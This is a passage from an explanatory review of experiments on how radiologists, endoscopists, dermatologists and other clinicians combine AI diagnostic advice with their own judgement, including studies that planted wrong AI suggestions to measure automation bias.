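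One of the paper's listed affiliations is the artificial intelligence group of Cosmo AI, which developed the software and had an obvious interest in a favourable result. Registering the analyses publicly and releasing the raw data, which outside researchers have used, offer some protection against this. Neither safeguard prevents generous wording, such as the gloss about five and seven lesions or the abstract's unqualified claim to have beaten the AI.

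The endoscopists also worked under easier conditions than in a clinic, with no patient waiting and as much time as they liked. This matters less for naming a polyp than for finding one because, as Introzzi and colleagues point out, an endoscopist normally stops steering and searching to make an optical diagnosis. The viewers' lack of control over the camera may matter more. In a real colonoscopy, an endoscopist who is unsure can move closer, rinse the polyp or change the lighting. Here they had to rely on footage filmed by someone else, who had been using the same software with its labels on the screen. The "analysing" message tells the endoscopist to keep the polyp in view, so the software may have influenced even the footage for the unaided session. Early studies of optical diagnosis in live procedures, which Introzzi and colleagues review, found no significant benefit for experienced endoscopists,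 and one found none for inexperienced endoscopists either.

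## Experiments with radiologists and other image readers

The colonoscopy experiment suggested that endoscopists weigh an AI's opinion against their own roughly as Bayesian reasoning recommends, but it couldn't show how far they fell short of that ideal. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues set out to measure this in a larger experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average.

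### Chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions

The X-rays came from the records of 324 patients at Stanford. Every radiologist saw the images, and the researchers independently varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions and the patient's history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This gave four conditions: X-ray alone, X-ray with AI, X-ray with history, and X-ray with both. The AI, CheXpert, is a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives the probability that each of several abnormalities is present, using only the image. Radiologists with the history therefore had information that the AI lacked, which is one reason to expect synergy.

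The main results concern two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. For each, the radiologists moved a slider to give the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history.

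The researchers used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists read different patients under each condition, so nobody could remember an earlier answer. In the second, 33 radiologists read every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without AI and then with it. With the last two designs, the researchers could see how a radiologist's answer about the same X-ray changed between conditions.

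The AI alone had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not significantly improve their average agreement with the panel. On average, then, the experiment shows neither augmentation nor synergy. Seeing the history reduced the radiologists' average distance from the panel's diagnosis by 4.0%. The panel had the history too, so part of that improvement may only reflect a tendency for people who read the same notes to lean the same way.

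The average combines helpful and harmful effects. The AI helped radiologists when it was confident that a finding was absent, but worsened their performance when its probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Reverberi and colleagues had advised manufacturers to make the AI's confidence easy to read. Uncertain predictions still misled these radiologists, even though they saw the exact probability and had completed 50 practice examples and a comprehension test.

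### Underweighting the AI and counting shared evidence twice

To explain the harm, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal Bayesian. Such a person starts with their own odds that a finding is present and multiplies them by the AI's likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more often the AI gives a particular output when the finding is present than when it is absent. The researchers allowed for departures from the ideal by adding two exponents:

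final odds = (AI's likelihood ratio)^b × (own odds)^d

For an ideal Bayesian, b and d are both 1. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. At that value of b, an AI output that should multiply the odds by 16 multiplies them by only about 2.

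Automation neglect wastes information, but it can't explain why the AI made some diagnoses worse. A radiologist whose only error is underweighting the AI still adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. Whenever the AI changes such a radiologist's decision, an ideal Bayesian would have changed it too.

The harm requires a second error, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. The radiologist's and the AI's opinions are correlated because both are based on the same X-ray. The likelihood ratio should therefore measure only what the AI adds to what the radiologist has already seen. A radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent counts the shared evidence twice, and may even revise their estimate in the wrong direction.

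Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients have an airspace opacity and the AI gives a probability of 40%. On its own, this output is evidence for an opacity, because it multiplies the odds by six. Now suppose a radiologist has noticed a suspicious shadow and puts the probability at 60%. For shadows like this one, the AI usually gives a much higher figure when the opacity is real, and it gives 40% twice as often when there is no opacity as when there is one. To this radiologist, 40% is evidence against an opacity, and their estimate should fall to 43%. If they treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own, their estimate will instead rise to 90% with full weight on the AI, or to 69% with the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated.

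To test for this error, the researchers estimated what an ideal Bayesian would have concluded from both opinions. They used data from the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without AI. A machine-learning model predicted the panel's diagnosis from each radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's outputs, and the researchers treated its predictions as the ideal. They then fitted three versions of the formula to the probabilities the radiologists had reported with AI. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fitted far better than the two in which they allow for it.

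A more direct comparison supports this. The table below groups the radiologists' assessments by how ignoring the overlap would affect the AI's evidence. The error is each assessment's distance from the panel's diagnosis on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the AI's evidence look weaker than it is | 25.1% | −0.095 |
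| Makes it look stronger than it is | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Makes it point the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three effects, weighted by their shares, almost exactly cancel out, so the average hardly moved. Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether radiologists might revise their probabilities only upwards, for fear of being sued over a missed finding. That can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists revised downwards when the AI gave a very low probability that anything was there.

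The method assumes that a radiologist's unaided probabilities capture everything their opinion shares with the AI's, and the researchers did not register this part of the analysis in advance. It is more certain that automation neglect exists than how large it is, because b was well below d in all three versions but ranged from 0.25 to 0.53. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analyses these data alongside a new experiment and also reports automation neglect. On the second error, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that an informative AI can make decisions worse if people misjudge how much its opinion depends on the same information as theirs.

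### Dividing cases between radiologist and AI

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's opinion with their own, it may be better not to show it to them. Agarwal and colleagues simulated a system in which the AI reads every X-ray first, and the probability it gives determines whether the AI alone, a radiologist without AI, or a radiologist with AI makes the diagnosis. They took the accuracy of each option from the experiment and set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. They counted a false alarm as half as costly as a missed finding, a ratio they inferred from the radiologists' own recommendations. Then they varied the dollar cost of a missed finding.

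For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. At higher costs, radiologists should read more of the cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI decides the cases in which it is confident there is no opacity, where it did better than radiologists even when they had its help. Radiologists read the uncertain cases, where they did better than the AI but its predictions tended to mislead them. The most accurate division would reduce errors and save $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time compared with having unaided radiologists read everything.

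The result depends on the radiologists' mistakes. If they were ideal Bayesians, seeing the AI's prediction would never make them do worse, and at a cost of $10,000 per missed finding, 79% of cases would go to a radiologist with AI. Training that corrected the mistakes would therefore weaken the argument for having radiologists and AI work separately. Nobody in the experiment received feedback over months of use, so it doesn't show whether such training would work.

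The simulation covers one finding at a time, but a hospital needs each X-ray checked for everything. A radiologist might still have to open an image that the AI had cleared of opacities, and then no time would be saved. Radiologists who knew they were receiving only the difficult cases might also read them differently. The re-analysis of the colonoscopy data by Berger and colleagues gives the general idea some support. In it, expert endoscopists and an AI also did better when neither saw the other's opinion first.

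### Which radiologists benefit

An average effect near zero could mean that the AI did little for anyone, or that it helped some radiologists and harmed others. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined 140 radiologists from the same experiment and all 15 findings that the AI predicted. Error was the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100. With AI, the change in a radiologist's average error ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a worsening of 1.3. These differences are sizeable because unaided errors ranged only from about 6 to 14 points. For judgments of whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the changes ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

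Yu and colleagues found that years of practice, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI, either separately or together. When they combined all three to make the prediction, the radiologists expected to gain more improved by 0.070 points, while those expected to gain less improved by 0.091.

Unaided skill did not reliably predict the benefit either. A radiologist who happens to have a bad day without AI will probably do better next time, with or without help. If researchers use the same unaided readings to measure both skill and improvement, this radiologist will look like a weak reader who improved because of the AI. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem, called regression to the mean, by measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. When they deliberately used the same patients for both,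 they found a strong but false relationship between skill and improvement.

This mistake can't explain why non-experts gained more in the colonoscopy study, because Reverberi and colleagues grouped endoscopists by experience, not by their scores. A simpler explanation for the difference between the two studies is that the AI in the X-ray experiment gave almost no benefit on average, which left little room for one group to gain more than another.

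The AI's accuracy mattered much more. When its probability was within 20 points of the panel's, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their errors rose by 16.8 points, although this happened in only 371 assessments. The study did not compare these results with the AI alone, so it can't show synergy.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) returned to the question with all 227 radiologists. After converting their probabilities into yes-or-no diagnoses, Martin found that accuracy over the 15 findings was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists tended to gain more, but the pattern became clear only after Martin also considered calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated gained more. This makes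 sense, because people who know how often they are wrong should be better at deciding when to take advice. But the evidence is limited, because only one of the three designs, with 35 radiologists, showed a clear link with calibration by itself, and in that design the reading with AI always came second.

### Skin lesions and the crowd

An earlier dermatology experiment found a much larger benefit. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 readers from 41 countries, over half of them board-certified dermatologists. The readers chose among seven diagnoses for magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions, first alone and then with one of several kinds of help. The study used 1,412 images from a public test set.

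When the readers saw the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Two other displays based on the same neural network did not improve accuracy. One gave only the probability that the lesion was malignant, and the other showed similar images with known diagnoses. A single probability of malignancy may help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy, but it does little to help distinguish among seven diagnoses.

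With AI support, individual readers were practically as accurate as the AI alone, which scored 76.9%. This is augmentation, but it makes the abstract's claim that AI support improves accuracy over "either AI or physicians alone" hard to defend for individual readers. The synergy came from a calculation that combined several readers' answers with the AI's. When Tschandl and colleagues pooled the answers of unaided readers, accuracy was 73.7%, and adding the AI's probabilities raised it to 81.0%, a clear improvement on the AI alone.

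Experts gained nothing from the AI when they were confident in their first diagnosis. They changed their minds in 30% of disagreements with it, compared with 54% when they were not confident. The least experienced readers tended to defer to the AI when it disagreed with them, even if they had been confident. In a further test, the researchers altered the AI's output to favour a wrong diagnosis, and readers at every level of experience did worse than they had alone.

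### Recent studies that also tested the AI alone

*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) is the most substantial recent comparison of all three conditions. In it, 61 readers from 17 countries assessed scans from 360 men, 122 of whom had clinically significant cancer. Each reader assessed 60 scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Readers saw half of the scans with AI first and the other half without it first, so practice could not favour either condition. The ground truth came from tissue samples or at least three years of follow-up, which is stronger evidence than a panel's opinion.

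AI raised the readers' AUC from 0.882 to 0.916, but the AI alone reached 0.947. Non-experts gained about three times as much as experts, and with AI they did better than experts without it. With AI, readers changed a patient's result from negative to positive in 278 of 3,660 readings, and from positive to negative in 330. The published sensitivities and specificities imply that about 360 of these 608 changes were corrections and about 250 were new mistakes. Some of the changes would have happened without AI, because readers don't always agree with their own earlier judgements.

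Smaller studies show that readers can use an AI in very different ways. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025), three radiologists checked children's abdominal X-rays for intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The AI alone detected 81.7% of affected children. The radiologists detected 49.7% without its help and 47.6% with it, so they can't have accepted many of its correct warnings. They did use it to dismiss false alarms, which raised their specificity from 77.1% to 93.0%, mainly because one radiologist had raised so many false alarms without it. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a study from Singapore, the AI alone had an AUC of 0.93. Junior and senior residents reached only 0.86 and 0.89 with its help, and neither group's improvement was large enough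 to rule out chance.

The best recent evidence of synergy comes from *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (2026). Five readers examined brain scans, 170 with a stroke and 80 without. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, while their specificity fell from 88.8% to 84.0%. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 94.1% but a specificity of only 50.0%. Overall accuracy on the 250 scans was 79.2% for the readers alone, 80.0% for the AI alone, and 88.4% for the readers with AI. The readers alone missed strokes that the AI marked, but they could recognise most of the AI's false alarms.

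| Study | Readers and cases | Readers alone | Readers with AI | AI alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 227 radiologists, 324 chest X-ray patients | 78% of readers below the AI's AUC | No significant average change | AUC 0.85 | Neither |
| Tschandl and colleagues | 302 readers, 1,412 skin images | 63.6% correct | 77.0% correct | 76.9% correct | Augmentation |
| Twilt and colleagues | 61 readers, 360 prostate scans | AUC 0.882 | AUC 0.916 | AUC 0.947 | Augmentation |
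| Intussusception study | 3 radiologists, children's abdominal X-rays | Sensitivity 49.7%, specificity 77.1% | Sensitivity 47.6%, specificity 93.0% | Both 81.7% | Fewer false alarms, no better detection |
| Stroke study | 5 readers, 250 brain scans | 79.2% correct | 88.4% correct | 80.0% correct | Synergy in accuracy |

A fixed rule can sometimes combine a radiologist's assessment with an AI's better than the radiologist does. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026), four radiologists assessed mammograms before and after seeing an AI's interpretation. The researchers also used a fixed rule to combine the radiologists' assessments with the AI's. The combination outperformed both the AI alone and the radiologists after they had seen its interpretation.

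### Enriched case sets and the laboratory setting

Most of these studies used a much higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic would see. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025), for example, drew its mammograms from collections in which 14% to 30% of cases were cancers. Ordinary breast screening detects cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. The higher proportion can change both the calculated benefit of AI and how readers behave.

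The stroke study shows how AI's effect on accuracy depends on how common the condition is. AI raised the readers' sensitivity by 16 percentage points and lowered their specificity by about 5. Because 68% of the scans showed strokes, this was a large improvement in accuracy. If the same sensitivities and specificities held where fewer than about 23% of patients had a stroke, the readers would make more errors with AI than without it. They might still prefer to use it, since a missed stroke can be much worse than a false alarm.

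The skin study has a related problem. Ordinary moles made up 57% of the images in the pool but 14% of those in each batch, because Tschandl and colleagues gave all seven diagnoses equal shares. The AI helped most with one of the rare diagnoses, a precancerous growth caused by sun damage, so equal shares gave that improvement more weight in the average than it would have in a clinic. A later study on the same platform, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), also used a fixed mix of diagnoses, with two melanomas and three moles in every ten images.

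The share of cancers in a set affects how far readers should trust an AI's warnings. If an AI has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 79% of its warnings are correct when 30% of the cases are cancers, but only 7% are correct when 0.8% are. A reader who usually accepts the warnings will usually be right at the higher rate, while a sensible reader will reject most of them at the lower rate. Readers who know or gradually notice that disease is common may also become quicker to report it, even without AI. An experiment with an enriched set can therefore make readers look more willing to follow an AI than they would be in practice.

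*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) avoided enrichment by starting with the records of 50,000 representative women. In British screening, two people normally read each mammogram, and further readers settle disagreements, which is called arbitration. The researchers replaced the second reader with an AI and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 stored cases from the old and new arrangements. The final results were similar. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two humans, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. Sensitivity was low because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The study shows that an AI could replace one reader, but it doesn't test whether using AI makes an individual reader more accurate.

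The arbitrators rejected many correct warnings. The human reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screening rounds, but only 9% were still flagged after arbitration. This suggests under-reliance, although some of the rejections were reasonable. Warren and colleagues reviewed 84 women with cancer whom the AI had correctly flagged and the arbitrators had cleared. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who found nothing suspicious there had little reason to call the woman back, even though she had cancer or would soon develop it.

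People may also read more or less carefully in the laboratory, where no patient depends on the answer and they know that someone is checking it. Agarwal and colleagues could examine this because a Stanford radiologist had originally diagnosed each of their patients in ordinary work. They found no discernible difference in accuracy between those diagnoses and the ones in the experiment. Offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference either. These results suggest that participants made their usual effort, but they give little indication of how radiologists would treat an AI's advice if they could be sued for following or ignoring it. Twilt and colleagues add that their readers used an unfamiliar online workstation, which may have affected their performance.

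A short experiment also can't show how trust develops. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it reported, but by the second year only 12%. The records can't show how much of the change came from learning when the software was right and how much from getting used to agreeing with it. Either way, radiologists new to an AI, as in most reader studies, may treat its advice quite differently from those who have used it for two years.

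## Experiments that give clinicians wrong or differently labelled advice

In an ordinary reader study, the AI's own mistakes are often on difficult cases that the clinician might have got wrong anyway, so it is hard to tell how many of the clinician's errors came from following the AI. Some researchers therefore decide in advance which advice will be wrong. Others change only the label on the advice, telling some clinicians that it comes from an AI and others that it comes from a person or a familiar test.

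### Wrong suggestions on scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

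| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists chose the suggested category about 80% of the time when it was right, and gave a wrong rating about 80% of the time when it was wrong. If most of those wrong ratings matched the suggestion, they accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. The very experienced radiologists were somewhat able to distinguish the two, accepting 82% of the right suggestions and at most 55% of the wrong ones. Over the 40 mammograms, these rates imply an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced, compared with 70% for someone who accepted every suggestion.

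*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the figures in the table as falls in accuracy, but each radiologist's two figures come from different mammograms. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. The experiment therefore shows a very large gap in accuracy between the two sets of mammograms, but not how much of it the suggestions caused.

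In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. The study shows that false alarms changed inexperienced readers' judgments, but with only 30 readings in each group, it can't rule out a modest effect on the very experienced.

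When the AI misses a cancer, the reader has to find it without a prompt, whereas a false alarm points to a spot that the reader can examine and dismiss. In a mammography experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at these cases. Some may never have formed their own opinion to weigh against the AI's. Experience can help a radiologist recognise a harmless lookalike, but it helps less if the radiologist doesn't look in the right place.

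### A biased AI and explanations of its predictions

The wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment followed no pattern that a radiologist could have learned. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) instead tested AI models with a systematic bias, which err in a consistent way, for example by suggesting pneumonia too readily in elderly patients. A clinician who knew what the model was relying on could in principle notice the bias, so the researchers also tested whether explanations helped.

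The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each assessed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was to be the cause. HealthDay (2023) reported that they assessed two of the cases without AI to establish their baseline accuracy. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations showed which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used.

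Predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. At these rates, the clinicians' accuracy would improve on average only if fewer than about 28% of the predictions they saw were biased. Even then, patients in the group that the model misjudges would bear most of the harm, which could be serious.

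Explanations of this kind show which part of an image a model relied on, but a clinician also needs to know whether what appears there supports the diagnosis. A highlighted patch of lung, for example, may be compatible with both pneumonia and heart failure. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, that researchers still had a lot to do to develop explanations that clinicians can understand. The experiment doesn't rule out that a different kind of explanation would work.

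### Flawed answers from a language model

A language model's diagnosis can come with a fluent argument, which might make a mistake more persuasive. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources. Half of the physicians had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

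One case described a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. Bihorac (2026) recounts in *When you work with intelligent machines* that the altered recommendation was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a usually fatal disease. It cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

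Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

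These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the cases that contained them, physicians in the second group were right in about 62% of those cases, against about 90% for the first group. One reason they still diagnosed most of these cases correctly may be that some of them did not read the flawed advice. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

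The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice. For example, if unaided physicians would have been right in 75% of the cases, good advice added about 15 points and bad advice removed about 13. We can't work out the real split from this trial. We also can't tell whether the training protected anyone because, as Bihorac points out, every participant had taken the course.

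A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a score averaged from the ratings of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings may work less well in practice because the researchers had added the errors themselves. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may make the same mistake and rate the recommendation green.

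Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. Wrong advice with explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. Physicians resisted wrong advice less when they saw the AI's opinion before forming their own.

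### Learning from results that contradict an AI

In the experiments described so far, clinicians had to spot an error from the details of a case. In practice, they may also learn that an AI is unreliable by seeing what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this kind of learning in two experiments with 223 self-reported physicians recruited through an online survey platform. Participants judged a treatment rather than diagnosing a disease, but the task began with an AI's classification of each patient.

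The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with a new drug of unproven effectiveness. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

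The AI's classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The researchers took the 50-point difference as the correct rating. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered whether or not they got the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Share of patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
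|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Experiment 1, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about ten fewer of the 30 patients labelled "low sensitivity" than of the 30 labelled "high sensitivity". Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, this meant about five fewer recoveries. On average, the physicians also left only about three of the "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients fare without the drug.

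It was partly reasonable for the physicians to keep believing the labels. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 "high sensitivity" and 17 "low sensitivity" patients. With so few patients, the recovery rates would often differ by 10 or 15 percentage points by chance, even though the drug worked equally well in both groups. The researchers had also given the physicians no reason to doubt the AI, so a physician who started with some confidence in it could weigh the evidence correctly and still believe the labels were informative.

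The ratings in the second experiment are harder to defend. Across both groups, the average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated. About 70% of the treated patients recovered, as did about 70% of the untreated ones, which makes a strongly effective drug very unlikely. But the AI isn't to blame for the whole mistake, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The researchers chose a high recovery rate for that reason. The experiment lacked a comparison group that saw no labels, so the clearest sign of the AI's influence is the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings.

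Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in earlier experiments with anonymous internet users. Physicians had little chance to do better than those users, because the disease was invented and their medical knowledge did not apply to it. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how physicians learn from outcomes, but little about whether medical knowledge protects against a wrong diagnosis.

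### The same advice with a different label

In *Do as AI Say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) tested whether wrong advice influences physicians more when they think it came from an AI. They had 265 physicians, about half of them radiologists, diagnose chest X-rays with the help of advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label, while physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate under either label. Apparent automation bias may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to follow advice.

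*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they thought the advice came from. This doesn't show that they relied on the advice appropriately, because physicians who accepted all advice would also adopt it equally from both sources.

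Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, found that labelling a result as coming from an AI made physicians rely on it much less, the opposite of automation bias. They asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to assess six imaginary patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the physicians estimated the probability of an infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. Some believed that the result came from an AI that had analysed the patient's medical history, and the others that it came from a dipstick, the paper strip doctors routinely use to test urine. The researchers gave both the same accuracy, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. The physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third practically ignored the AI.

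With this accuracy, a negative result should change a physician's mind more than a positive one. A positive result is twice as likely in a patient with an infection as in one without (80% against 40%), while a negative result is three times as likely in a patient without one (60% against 20%). A physician who starts with a 50% estimate of infection should therefore raise it to 67% after a positive result or lower it to 25% after a negative one. The physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick. With the AI, they responded about correctly to positive results but too weakly to negative ones, so they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

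The physicians who gave the AI too little weight in one situation also counted shared evidence twice in another, a mistake that Agarwal and colleagues had found in radiologists. In one part of the experiment, the researchers told physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account, so seeing that result as well should have changed nothing. But the physicians revised their estimates almost as much as when the two results were independent, and they prescribed more antibiotics when both were positive than when they saw only a positive AI result.

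These label experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they compare AI with different things. Gaube and colleagues and the faculty study compared it with a human expert, who can also be wrong unpredictably. Huang and colleagues compared an unfamiliar tool with a test the physicians had used throughout their careers, so the 41% in that study may reflect distrust of anything new as well as distrust of AI.

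### What predicts over-reliance

Experience usually helped clinicians resist wrong advice, as it did in the mammography, aneurysm and skin studies. Even so, very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating for more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The main exception is the colonoscopy study, where experts resisted wrong labels less than non-experts did, possibly because they were cautious about dismissing an adenoma. The very experienced aneurysm readers, by contrast, did not change their ratings in response to false alarms. Expertise seems to help clinicians recognise an error, but they may still accept advice they doubt if rejecting it could be dangerous.

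Confidence in one's own diagnosis also protects to some extent, as the dermatology experiment by Tschandl and colleagues and the colonoscopy study both suggested. Attitudes to AI predict behaviour less reliably. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither general attitudes to AI nor the perceived reliability of this AI predicted how strongly the labels affected treatment. Among the Danish physicians, sceptics and those who worried that the tool was opaque were more likely to ignore it. Scepticism may have affected behaviour only in the Danish study because those physicians could rely on symptoms they knew well, whereas the physicians in the Vinas experiment were treating an invented disease and had little besides the label to go on.

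The same difference suggests that people rely more on an AI when the task is harder for them, but none of these experiments tested this directly by planting the same error in easy and difficult cases. There is better evidence that the kind of error matters. A reader can inspect and reject a false alarm, but may search less carefully when the AI reports nothing, as the gaze measurements suggest. Experiments that plant only false alarms could therefore overstate how well clinicians resist an AI that misses disease.

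### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

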